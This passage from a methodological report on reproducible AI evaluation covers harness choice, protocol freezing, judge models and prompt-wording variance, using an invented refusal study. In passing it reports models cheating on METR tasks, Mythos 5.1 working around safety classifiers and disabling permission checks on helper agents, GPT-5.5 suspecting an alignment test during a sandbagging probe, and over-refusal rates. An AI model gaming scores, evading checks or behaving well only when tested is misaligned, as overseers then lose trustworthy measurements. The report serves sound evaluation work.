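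Belz's 2021 paper classifies the run-time environment (the software in which the program runs) in two ways. The table of the eight scores puts it among the conditions of the procedure, but the list of conditions that researchers might record puts it under the object. Both placements make sense, because the environment can be part of the thing under test or part of the apparatus for testing it. An AI model's harness is ambiguous in the same way.

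A team can decide whether a setting belongs to the evaluation object, the instrument or the conditions by imagining a change to it. If the claim would then be about something else, the setting is part of the object. If the team would be measuring the same thing in a different way, the setting is part of the instrument. Other settings, such as the date or the number of runs, are conditions. Safeguards are part of the object when the claim is about a product that people can use. The judge and the scoring rule are nearly always part of the instrument.

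Changing the measuring instrument can alter a result as much as changing the object being evaluated. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, estimates the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and when METR stopped counting those, the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it routinely updates the evaluation. Comparing Opus 5's rate in one card with Fable 5.1's rate in another would therefore mean comparing two instruments as well as two models.

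### How the claim places the harness

In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company separates three kinds of claim and recommends a harness for each.

For a claim about capability, evaluators should use the strongest credible setup, meaning the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ. A score doesn't measure capability if the harness or budget keeps the model from doing something it could otherwise do. OpenAI's main example is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for security exercises. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI's summary doesn't specify whether that means 59 percentage points or 59%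 more than before, and "up to" suggests that it is the largest of several gains. The exact figure matters less than the continued rise, which means that the score at 100 million tokens is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A lower bound is much better evidence that a model can do something than that it cannot. Suppose one team reports that a model solves 30% of a set of tasks, and a second team with a better harness gets 50%. The second result is consistent with a claim that the model can solve at least 30%, but it contradicts a claim that the model's capability is about 30%. So the first team has to state whether it holds constant one particular harness or a rule such as "the best harness we can build within 100 million tokens". Under such a rule, a second team that builds its own harness is still running a replication.

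A low success rate at a fixed budget can also obscure how cheap success is. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success when a user can try again. If each attempt costs $c$ and independently succeeds with probability $p$, a success costs $c/p$ on average. At a hypothetical price of \$50 per attempt and a success rate of 2%, a success costs \$2,500 on average, which many attackers could afford.

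OpenAI recommends that a study claiming one model outperforms another test both with the same tasks, scoring and budget, using either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. It cites METR, which uses a shared set of tasks and a few reusable scaffolds, as a good example. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup.

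A shared harness can favor some models over others. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 withholds a feature that OpenAI's models use in OpenAI's own products, and a model that relied less on that feature would lose less. OpenAI has suggested its open-source Codex program as a shared harness for testing coding agents, but that could favor OpenAI's models. Developers tune their harnesses to their own models, so a competitor's model might do worse in Codex than in its own harness. Using several harnesses guards against this better than using any single one. ARC Prize now reports and labels results for both of its harnesses, on the grounds that one shows how models compare through the same minimal interface and the other shows how well each model does with the features its provider designed for it.

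For claims about safeguards, OpenAI recommends matching the test setup to the adversary. If the claim is that the safeguards withstand experts, the testers need experts' tools and a comparable budget. A test with simple prompts supports only a narrower claim, while too large a budget makes a break look likelier or more severe than it would be in practice. When AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its specialists built their own harness. Such a study can therefore involve two harnesses. The harness in which the provider serves the model is part of the evaluation object, and the one the attacker uses is part of the instrument. If a report mentions only "the harness", readers can't tell which of the two it is.

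Safeguards can also lower a model's score in a capability study, because a model that refuses a dangerous task scores as if it couldn't do it. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a version without the safeguards. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 when it wants to know the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 when it wants to know what the general public will get.

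### Claims about tendencies

In a footnote, OpenAI says it does not try to resolve how outside evaluators should test for misalignment or propensity (what a model tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving its user or working around a restriction). It adds that a harness that supports longer tasks may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to watch for.

A team that searches for the harness in which a model deceives people most often may learn that deception is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. The strongest credible setup therefore isn't an obvious choice for a safety study. The classification of factors suggests four options, each supporting a different claim.

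1. Hold the harness constant at that of one product. The claim is then about how that product behaves.
2. Make the harness a design factor, and report the rate of the behaviour in each of a few named harnesses.
3. Make the harness a random factor, and estimate the average rate over a stated pool of harnesses that people use.
4. Search for the harness that brings out the behaviour most. The claim is then that the model can behave this way, which is close to a claim about capability.

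Option 1 suits a decision about releasing one product, and developers can sometimes measure the rate in real use. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and still rarer cases in which the model launched helper agents with the permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a team that examined 1,000 randomly chosen completions would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing any. This is a good reason to also run option 4, as long as nobody reads its result as a frequency.

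Option 3 supports the broadest claim, but it needs a pool of harnesses that represents how people use models, and no such pool exists. If different harnesses produce different kinds of misbehaviour, as OpenAI suspects they may, the average also combines those kinds into one number. Until researchers know more about how scaffolds affect measured safety, option 2 is the better default for a claim that extends beyond one product.

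The test situation can affect a tendency as well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 a context in which high scores might lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its deployment, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison versions. The good behaviour may therefore be specific to situations that look like tests. To make a broader claim, a team has to treat the situation as a random factor and include situations that don't look like tests.

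### Five kinds of study

OpenAI's three kinds of claim, even with tendencies added, don't cover human uplift trials, which are a common kind of safety study. These trials measure how much access to a model improves people's performance at a task compared with existing tools such as internet search, often by randomly assigning people to one or the other. The table gives a starting point for all five kinds, though the wording of a particular claim can change any entry.

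| Study | Object | Held-constant factors | Random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model with the strongest credible harness and tools | Model version, safeguards on or off, harness or the rule for building it, budget, scoring rule | Tasks, runs |
| Safeguard | The model with its safeguards, as users get it | Model version, safeguard settings, the adversary's skill, access and budget, definition of a break | Harmful requests, attackers, attempts |
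| Comparison | Two or more named models, each a level of a design factor | Harness or set of harnesses, budget, scoring rule | Tasks, runs |
| Behavioural tendency | The model in one named harness, or in each of several | Model version, safeguards, definition of the behaviour, judge | Situations, instruction wordings, runs (and harnesses, if the claim covers them in general) |
| Human uplift | The model, safeguards and interface that participants use | The tools of the comparison group, participants' training, time allowed, scoring rule | Participants, their conversations with the model |

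Attackers are random in the safeguard row because a claim about "experts" covers more people than the few the team hired. One group of testers is a single draw from that population no matter how many requests it sends, much as the first refusal study had a single wording. In the uplift row, people are the units, so a thousand extra messages from the same twenty participants add little information. The comparison group's tools also matter because uplift is a difference between two groups. If ordinary search engines improve, measured uplift can fall even though the model is unchanged.

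In all five rows the model belongs to the object, but for some claims the object is a written procedure. A researcher may propose such a procedure and claim that it works on language models generally. It could be an instruction that makes models refuse more reliably, a prompt for an automated judge or a set of steps for catching deception. The procedure's exact text is then held constant and the model becomes a random factor, so replicating the study means applying the same text to new models. Belz's framework allows for this because it describes the measurement method and the object by the same kinds of conditions when both are computer programs.

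Anthropic's figures can illustrate the reverse case. Four of its models have a harmless-response rate both on the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai. The rate is higher on claude.ai by 4.9 points for Fable 5.1, 2.2 for Opus 5, 2.5 for Sonnet 5 and 2.6 for Fable 5. If the question is whether system prompts of this kind help, all four results point in the same direction. But one developer trained all four models, so they are a narrow sample of language models. Anthropic also does not say in its account of the test that all four received the same system prompt. If each had its own, the evaluation object would be Anthropic's way of writing system prompts, which is much harder for another team to copy.

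The evaluation object can also include both a procedure and a model. If a company claims that its safety instruction works on its own model, a replication holds both constant, and a test on another company's model is an extension.

### What reporting guidance asks for

Several groups have listed what an evaluation report should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this checklist, a report should identify the object by stating the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during testing and the techniques used to elicit performance. If the study used an automated judge, the report should state the underlying model, any modifications to it and whether its marks were compared with those of human or other automated graders. The checklist also covers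 which results would count against the report's conclusions and whether the team registered these conditions in advance.

The item on mitigations addresses a misleading reporting practice. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that developers sometimes report results only from models with safeguards already applied. These results can understate how dangerous a model would be if someone later bypassed its safeguards.

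The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an international group of government AI institutes, gives broader advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The advice covers the purpose of the test, the context of use, the model version and settings such as temperature and prompts, the judge's prompt and version, confidence intervals and conflicts of interest. It also distinguishes testing what happens when a user asks once from testing what happens when users ask the same thing in hundreds of ways. In the refusal study, the first test would measure an average rate, and the second would measure the chance that at least one attempt gets through.

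OpenAI's list is the most detailed on the harness and the budget, which it specifies in turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost. STREAM's summary checklist has no separate item for the budget, and the network's list doesn't mention it, although the AISI example shows how much it can matter. STREAM and the network's list cover judges more fully than OpenAI's does. A team that combined the three lists would have a good description of what it tested.

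It would still lack a statement of which settings a second team may change and which it must keep, because none of the three has an item for this. In the metrology definitions that Belz reprints, by contrast, a specification of reproducibility conditions should give the conditions changed and unchanged, as far as is practical. Without such a statement, a long list of settings can mislead readers into taking every item as part of the claim.

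Some details cannot safely be published. The network advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test items, insights from adversarial testing and test sets that could end up in the training data of later models. How much this hinders replication depends on the role of the withheld factor. If the test items are random, a second team needs the rule for drawing them more than the items themselves, and the network recommends publishing how evaluators built and validated the dataset, possibly with synthetic examples. If the withheld detail is held constant, such as an attacker's exact harness, outsiders can't replicate the study at all. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report. They concede that even a very detailed report may not allow replication when the model, scaffold or test is private.

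### A declaration for the refusal study

The first team in the refusal example can now state what it is testing. The details below are invented, like the rest of the example, and are based on the full claim the team might have made.

| Part | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The average refusal rate over harmful requests from the stated pool and over developers' wordings of the instruction, with one attempt per request |
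| Object: model | Version 3, under the provider's dated name for it, with extended reasoning off |
| Object: safeguards | The provider's default filters, which the team cannot switch off |
| Object: harness | The provider's API; one request per conversation; no tools, memory or retries; no system prompt apart from the instruction |
| Instrument: judge | One named model under its dated name, with its full prompt published |
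| Instrument: scoring rule | An answer is a refusal if it gives no help with the requested harm. An answer that declines and then helps anyway is not a refusal. A request that the filters block counts as refused, and the team also reports the number of blocks |
| Conditions | Temperature 0.7; answers of at most 1,000 tokens; dates of testing |
| A replication draws anew | Requests, by the published rule; wordings, from the published list; the model's answers |
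| Reported separately | Instruction placed before the conversation, and instruction placed inside the user's message |
| Withheld | The text of the requests, which a government institute holds and can share with vetted teams |

The dated model name matters because a provider can change the model behind a general name. The sentence about answers that decline and then help is included because Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many of these answers even when they discouraged the activity, and a more lenient judge might have marked them as refusals.

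A difference in the safeguards row could explain the whole gap between the two studies. Suppose the filters blocked 32 of the first team's 400 requests before the model saw them, and the judge marked each block as a refusal. The model itself then refused 312 requests, and nobody knows what it would have done with the other 32, so its own refusal rate on the full 400 could be anywhere from 78% to 86%. If the second team used a provider that hosts the model without filters, it could find 78% even with the same model, the same judge and requests of the same quality, and both reports would still name the model as "version 3".

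## Freezing the protocol

The filters and the judge's rules in that declaration could each change the refusal rate by several points. A team that settles them after reading the answers can unintentionally bias its result. Freezing a protocol means writing it down, dating it and ending all changes before the run whose results will count. The team develops the evaluation on separate tasks, deposits a dated specification, runs the evaluation once and logs every departure from the plan. The claim and the declared object determine which factors go into the specification.

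### Developing on separate tasks

Evaluations rarely work at the first attempt. Instructions are ambiguous, tools crash, or the judge misreads a common kind of answer. The team has to run the evaluation to find these faults, but adjusting it on the same items used for the reported results biases those results.

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score, but all 20 have a true success rate of 60%. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100}$, or 4.9 points. If the scores varied independently, the highest would on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, and the team would report about 69%. The prompts share their tasks, so the actual overestimate would be smaller. Still, a second team with new tasks would tend to get a score closer to 60% and would seem to have failed to replicate the result.

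In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide to current practice. The guide lists tuning on the items used for the reported results among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends splitting the items into three non-overlapping sets: two to five items to try by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation, which nobody looks at during tuning. A footnote adds that these shares are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

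The guide mainly covers capability tests and leaves out refusal tests. The shares would suit a refusal study poorly, because the team has little to tune. The team needs to set aside some requests to check the judge's prompt, and it can use the rest in the evaluation. With 500 requests, keeping only 125 for the final run would give an 86% refusal rate a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points if the team kept 400.

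### Writing the specification

Peng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SURE-EVAL*, describe a system for testing speech models, which transcribe or produce speech. Before each run, the system commits to two records, one for how the model runs and one for how its outputs become a score:

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{exec}} = \langle M, R, H, Q, \Pi_{\text{infer}} \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{score}} = \langle D, O, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{E} \rangle.$$

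The fields carry over to language models fairly easily. The right-hand column applies them to the invented refusal study.

| Record | Field | Entry for the refusal study |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | $M$: model and exact revision | Version 3, under its dated name |
| Execution | $R$: runtime and the code around the model | The provider's API and the version of the team's own code |
| Execution | $H$: hardware | Unknown, because the provider chooses it |
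| Execution | $Q$: numerical precision | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Execution | $\Pi_{\text{infer}}$: settings for producing an answer | Temperature 0.7, at most 1,000 tokens, no retries |
| Scoring | $D$: exact dataset | The 400 requests, and the rule for drawing them |
| Scoring | $O$: output format and extraction | The whole answer, with a rule for blocked, empty and cut-off answers |
| Scoring | $\mathcal{K}$: normalisation | Any text the team removes before the judge reads the answer |
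| Scoring | $\mathcal{E}$: metric and aggregation | The judge's dated name and prompt; refusals divided by requests |

Peng and colleagues treat two results as directly comparable only if the relevant fields match or belong to a class declared compatible. Each component of the scoring route has an identifier and a revision number, because a label such as "latest" will soon point to something else. After the system commits to the records, changing the dataset, answer setting, normalisation rule or metric requires a new record and a new run identity.

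The two records describe a single run, so the team should also mark which entries a second team keeps and which it draws again, as it does in its declaration.

To see how much unrecorded settings might matter, Peng and colleagues remeasured the published error rates of three speech-producing programs on the same two test sets, this time recording the settings. On the English set, all three error rates fell by between 0.23 and 0.52 percentage points, with the largest drop from 1.83% to 1.31%. On the Chinese set, the changes ranged from −0.02 to +0.10 points. The programs ranked in the same order as before on both sets. Many settings may have differed at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which ones caused the changes.

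*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a closer precedent for a safety study. It measures how often language models refuse biology research requests. Its 141 requests are in 47 groups of three. Requests in a group share the same task, but the target protein is harmless, borderline or dual-use (work on it could serve research or harm). Weidener and colleagues sent every request five times to each of 19 models. They froze the requests under a named version in their code repository before evaluating any model. Before the main run, they also froze the rubric and the configuration of the three judge models as numbered files.

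They withheld the text of 15 further requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, but published a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single letter. A vetted researcher who later obtains the requests can therefore check that they are the original ones. The refusal team could also publish hashes of the requests it has left with a government institute.

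The credibility of a protocol's date depends on who keeps the record. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) compared ways of testing air pollution forecasts. They dated the full protocol for their confirmation run before they selected its monitoring stations, then ran it once without adjustment. But they kept the document themselves, and they concede that this does not replace independent verification. Depositing the protocol with an outside registry takes little effort, and a team that can't publish the details can deposit a hash of the document instead.

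### Why the scoring rule needs freezing

The scoring rule mattered even more in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol than it had for GPT-5.4. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, and METR called none of the three robust.

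If cheating counts as failure, the result measures how often the model solves tasks as intended. If it counts as success, the result also includes any cheating that the scoring program accepts. Leaving out the cheated runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard. Before the run, the team should choose one of these methods for its headline result, define cheating, and say how it will look for it. The International Network gives examples such as searching for the answers online and disabling tests that fail, and it recommends checking automated cheating detectors against human labels.

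Freezing the rule would have prevented anyone from picking the most convenient of the three figures afterwards, but it would not have made METR's estimate robust. When the result depends this heavily on the rule, readers need all the figures, which METR gave them.

A rubric for single answers also leaves open how to combine them. In RefusalBench the judges give each answer one of five labels. Weidener and colleagues define the headline refusal rate in their methods as direct refusals plus non-responsive answers (off-topic, cut off or empty), but in their results section as direct plus indirect refusals, where an indirect refusal deflects the request or answers a narrower one. The two definitions give nearly the same rate over all models (30.4% and 30.2%), but they can give very different rates for individual models on the dual-use requests.

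| Model | Direct + non-responsive | Direct + indirect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 31.0% | 42.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.7% | 0.0% |

MiniMax M2.7 refuses more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by one definition and less often by the other. A specification should therefore include the formula for the headline number, and preferably the code that computes it, tested on made-up labels.

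### Freezing a value or a procedure

A specification can freeze a value, such as one exact prompt, or a procedure for producing that value. For example, the procedure might be to write ten prompts for each model, try each on 50 tuning tasks, and keep the best, using at most five million tokens for the search. Both approaches are legitimate, but they support different claims.

Freezing the value is fair when the claim is about that value, as in a study of one product with its own system prompt, or when the question is how several models behave under identical conditions. Freezing the procedure is fairer when the claim is about what models can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The steps, the budget and the rule for stopping must be the same for every model. A developer that spends a month tuning prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's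 has followed two procedures, even if it describes both in the same words.

In 2024 METR published example guidelines for a procedure of this kind. Evaluators improve the model's prompts, tools and training on a development set, then run the model on a test set. They sort the failures into three types and treat each differently.

| Type of failure | Example | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix for practically all tasks | The program cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it, or count the run as a success |
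| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a technical concept | Leave it, after a good-faith attempt on the development set |
| Tradeoff: a fix for one task may harm others | The model checks every step and runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or leave it after a reasonable fix on the development set |

Development ends when the evaluators have dealt with all spurious failures and all other major types of failure. It can also end once they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. A reviewer can later read the transcripts of the failed test runs and check that the evaluators classified each failure correctly. METR warned that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

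The procedure deliberately favours a high score, because METR wanted to know what a model could do after moderate further effort. A safety team can't always use it. The ARC Evals guidelines count ethical refusals as spurious failures, since a small amount of extra training would probably remove them. That makes sense in a study of dangerous capabilities, but in a refusal study it would exclude the behaviour the team is measuring.

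The institutes' 2026 guide still recommends separate tuning data, and it distinguishes producing answers from scoring them. The International Network advises evaluators always to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, but to standardise prompts and settings as strictly as the evaluation's purpose requires. It also asks them to record every setting they tried, including those they dropped, and why they made their final choice.

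A replication of a claim about one prompt should use that prompt, but if the claim is about tuned performance, the replication should repeat the tuning. Repeating a procedure is harder than copying a value, because two teams that both make a "good-faith attempt" will write different prompts. The final prompt therefore depends partly on luck. If a program does the tuning, the team can freeze its code, and the result depends less on who carries out the steps.

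### The confirmatory run and the log of deviations

Before the full run, the team should send a few items through every step, from request to final score. Peng and colleagues' system does this with the committed records rather than a simplified version. If the test fails, the system stops and reports the run as blocked. It is not allowed to skip the faulty step and publish a partial score under the original records.

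The team then does the confirmatory run once and reports the result, whatever it is. Monahan and da Silva had hoped to use features of the pollution data to predict where the ranking of models would be unstable. They decided in advance that their index had to explain at least 15% of the variation (by adjusted $R^2$). It explained 10.5%, so they reported the failure and did not apply the index to their American data.

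Some things will go wrong even after the protocol is frozen. Weidener and colleagues expected 13,395 answers on the main benchmark, but six trials timed out. They reported the number and checked that the losses followed no pattern. For each such event, the team should log the date, the change, the reason, whether anyone had already seen results, and, if they can compute it, the effect on the headline number. The table gives invented entries for the refusal study.

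| Event | Had anyone seen results? | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Three requests time out | No | Sends them again, as the specification allows, and logs it |
| The judge marks empty answers as refusals, and the specification has no rule for them | Yes, for 60 answers | Reports the rate with and without the empty answers |
| The scoring code counts one answer twice | Yes | Corrects the code, rescores everything and publishes both results |
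| The provider withdraws the judge halfway through | Yes | Rescores all saved answers with one new judge, under a new version of the protocol |

The most important fact about a change to the protocol is whether anyone had seen results when it was made. A correction made before then can hardly favour a particular outcome, but a later one might, even if it was made for a good reason. The institutes' guide suggests version numbers that distinguish major redesigns, smaller additions and bug fixes. A small change in version number doesn't mean the scores stayed comparable, since a one-line fix to the scoring code can move a result further than a redesign.

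### What escapes the freeze

Even a specification that looks complete leaves choices to whoever carries it out. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students each implement one protocol on three of 18 datasets. They trained standard prediction programs on growing amounts of data and fitted the curve

$$\text{error}(N) = a N^{-b} + c,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $b$ measures how quickly the error falls. Everyone used the same random seed, so strict compliance should have given identical curves.

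Ding examined the 71 combinations of dataset and model type that at least five students had covered. Every student got the same $b$ in only 13 of them. Across all 71, the standard deviation of $b$ between students averaged 14.4% of its mean. Ding attributes the spread to steps that the protocol left open, such as how to convert categories into numbers and what to do with missing values.

The spread varied widely around that average. It was below 5% in 36 of the 71 combinations, so agreement was typically quite good. In ten it was 30% or more, which Ding considers more consistent with programming errors than with honest differences in interpretation. These were classical programs run on small tables of data, so the 14% should not be assumed to hold for language models. Researchers can still use the same approach as a low-effort test of a specification, by asking a colleague who has not seen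 the code to implement it independently and looking at where the two implementations differ. Agreement would not prove that either is right because, as Ding notes, people with the same habits can make the same mistake.

A hosted model can change during a study if the provider switches a general name to a newer version. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless requests and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. A team that requested "the current Opus" over several weeks could have mixed results from the two. A dated name prevents this as long as the provider honours it, but the filters around the model may still change. Anthropic's models gave the same reason code for 99.8% of their refusals, and Weidener and colleagues conclude that they measured Anthropic's whole access path more than the model's weights. If that is right, Anthropic could change the refusal rate without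 changing the model.

The provider may also change how it serves a model, for example by storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The institutes suggest comparing results on the exploratory items with published scores. With five items, this check can catch only large faults. A model with a true success rate of 80% gets all five right about 33% of the time, and one that has dropped to 60% still does so about 8% of the time. A better check would be to set aside perhaps 100 control requests and send each several times at the start, middle and end of the study. Some answers will differ even at temperature zero, so the team needs the repeats to learn how much variation is normal.

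Judges are hosted models too. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three benchmarks of how well language models give mental health support. The original judge for MentalBench, GPT-4o, was still available, and they got nearly identical results when they used it on the same models as before. Providers had withdrawn the judges for MentalChat16K, so exact reproduction was impossible. Sprigler and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had the new judges score the same saved responses.

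The new judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure. The largest drops were in empathy, active listening and holistic understanding, while safety and open-mindedness changed less. Replacing a judge that only has to recognise refusals may therefore change scores less than replacing one that grades empathy, though the study didn't test this. The researchers also replaced these judges knowingly. A silent update could shift scores in the same way, but the results don't show how often that happens.

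### When the instrument has to change

When a team has to replace a judge, correct faulty tasks or move to new software, it should give the instrument a new version number and avoid putting old and new scores in one series as if they were comparable. If the old models are still available, the team can retest them, as METR did for Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision of its measurements.

When the team replaces a judge, it doesn't need the old models if it saved their answers. It can have the old and new judges score the same answers, and any difference beyond the judges' ordinary run-to-run variation comes from the judges. The team has to do this before the provider withdraws the old judge. If that judge is already gone, the team can use a sample of answers with human labels to compare the two, which is a good reason to label some at the start. A judge whose weights the team can download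 and store is safer, although the software that runs it can also change.

The two instruments must score the same items. Monahan and da Silva learned this when they shifted their forecasting models' retraining date by about two weeks and measured how much the ranking of models changed, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 2 (a complete reversal). In an early version, the shift also changed which forecasts they scored, and the ranking changed by 0.721. When they kept the scored forecasts the same, it changed by 0.230, so most of the apparent effect had come from comparing different test items.

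RefusalBench has a smaller case of the same problem. Weidener and colleagues barred judges from scoring models made by the same company. When they added an NVIDIA model, they had to drop the NVIDIA judge, so two judges scored that model instead of the three that scored the others. Keeping the rule fixed therefore changed the instrument. With two judges, every disagreement is a tie, so the tie-breaking rule matters more. The simplest remedy would be to have the same two judges rescore a sample of the other models' saved answers (excluding Meta's, since one of the judges is a Meta model) and report how much the rates change.

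### Does a freeze make the question too narrow?

A team that followed all of this advice could still get a very precise refusal rate for only one prompt, one judge and one week. Critics of strict protocols can point to evidence that such a result may not hold under other conditions. Monahan and da Silva tested the same forecasting models in two standard ways, training them once or retraining them every month. The choice changed which model was best at 35.3% of 425 European monitoring stations. Small changes within each method changed the best model at 0.8% and 4.9% of stations. They conclude that a claim that one model is better, when based on one protocol, is conditional on that protocol.

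RefusalBench used a single system prompt, which described every model as a helpful computational biology assistant. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternatives on 36 of the requests with five models, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 points for the Anthropic models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. The ranking of the providers stayed the same, but a refusal rate measured under one prompt can be nearly useless for predicting the same model's rate under another.

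A frozen protocol can include any number of conditions, as long as the team chooses them in advance. The objection therefore applies only to protocols that hold everything at one level. Monahan and da Silva's frozen protocol included both ways of testing. They applied it once to 271 stations of the original type that they had not examined before and to 520 beside traffic or industry, and the pattern appeared again. Freezing the protocol made a broad claim more credible, because they could not have picked the stations or methods to suit it.

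A frozen protocol can still lock in a mistake, or a harness that becomes outdated within months. The team then has to finish the run, report it with the fault logged, and correct it in the next version. Each condition the team adds can also make its results less precise. If the refusal team freezes a list of 40 wordings and a rule for drawing from it, instead of a single wording, its margin of error might well be wider for the same number of requests.

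## Sampling and analysing the factors that may vary

How much wider the margin gets depends on how strongly the wording affects refusals and on how many wordings the team tests. To estimate this, the team needs a population of wordings, a random sample from it, and an analysis that accounts for every random factor. The same applies to requests, judges and anything else the claim leaves free to vary.

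### Defining a population and drawing from it

A population needs a membership rule so that its levels are exchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) therefore requires all variants of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode.

The rule for excluding prompt variants can decide the result. Messing tried five prompt variants on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Four of them gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off early. Messing excluded it for violating the answer-format requirement. Among the remaining four, the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean score. If he had kept the fifth and marked the broken-off responses as wrong, the prompt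 would have accounted for 70%. The exclusion seems reasonable, but a rule that can change the result this much should be in the frozen protocol.

For the refusal study, the rule might admit any English instruction of 20 to 200 words that describes a product and its users, and exclude instructions that tell the model when to refuse. To get a pool of such instructions, a researcher often writes ten paraphrases or asks a language model for them. If one paraphrase lowers the refusal rate by 15 points, that shows wording matters, however the team chose the paraphrases. But finding little change across them wouldn't show that wording is unimportant, because ten versions of one sentence probably differ less from each other than instructions by ten developers would, and so are likely to understate the variation.

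Researchers can limit their conclusions to the items in a convenience set, as Li and Ni do with their fixed grid of prompts, or extend them to other items that the same process could produce. If a named model wrote the paraphrases in response to a published prompt, a second team can generate new ones in the same way, although few developers may write like that model.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes a more ambitious assumption by treating three families of prompts (a basic one, one for step-by-step reasoning, and one modelled on adding retrieved documents) as a sample from a wider universe of common strategies. Three hand-picked strategies are weak evidence about that universe. They may also be too different to pool, since Messing advises treating direct and step-by-step prompting as levels of a design factor.

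A better pool for the refusal study would be instructions that developers have published. The team could remove duplicates, apply its rule, number the remaining instructions and select from them with a random number generator. Published instructions may differ from private ones, but the team can name the pool in its claim and another team can draw from it again. The team also has to choose weights, because giving every instruction the same chance yields an average over developers, while weighting by number of users yields an average over conversations.

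Some populations have parts that every study should cover. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of automated essay grading, treats writing tasks and raters as random but keeps two types of task fixed, because every version of the test will include new tasks of both types. The refusal team could likewise keep the categories of harm and their shares fixed and draw new requests within each category.

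Evaluators should also count independent draws separately from items. If they write 100 requests and make four versions of each, they have 400 items but only 100 independent draws from the population of requests.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose the team sends every request under every wording, one or more times. Let $Y_{iwr}$ be 1 if the model refuses request $i$ under wording $w$ in run $r$, and 0 otherwise. We can split each score into an overall average and four deviations:

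$$Y_{iwr} = \mu + a_i + b_w + c_{iw} + e_{iwr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the refusal rate over the whole population. The term $a_i$ is how much more or less often the model refuses request $i$ than average, and $b_w$ is the same for wording $w$. A wording may also have an unusual effect on a particular request, which $c_{iw}$ captures, and $e_{iwr}$ is the chance variation left in a single run. Each of these four deviations averages zero over the population. Their variances, $s_i$, $s_w$, $s_{iw}$ and $s_r$, are called variance components.

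The team reports the mean over $n_i$ requests, $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ runs. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides their variance by $n$, so we only need to count how many draws of each deviation the mean contains. It contains $n_i$ request deviations and $n_i n_w$ combinations of request and wording, with $n_r$ runs of each combination. It contains only $n_w$ wording deviations, however many requests the team sends. The deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

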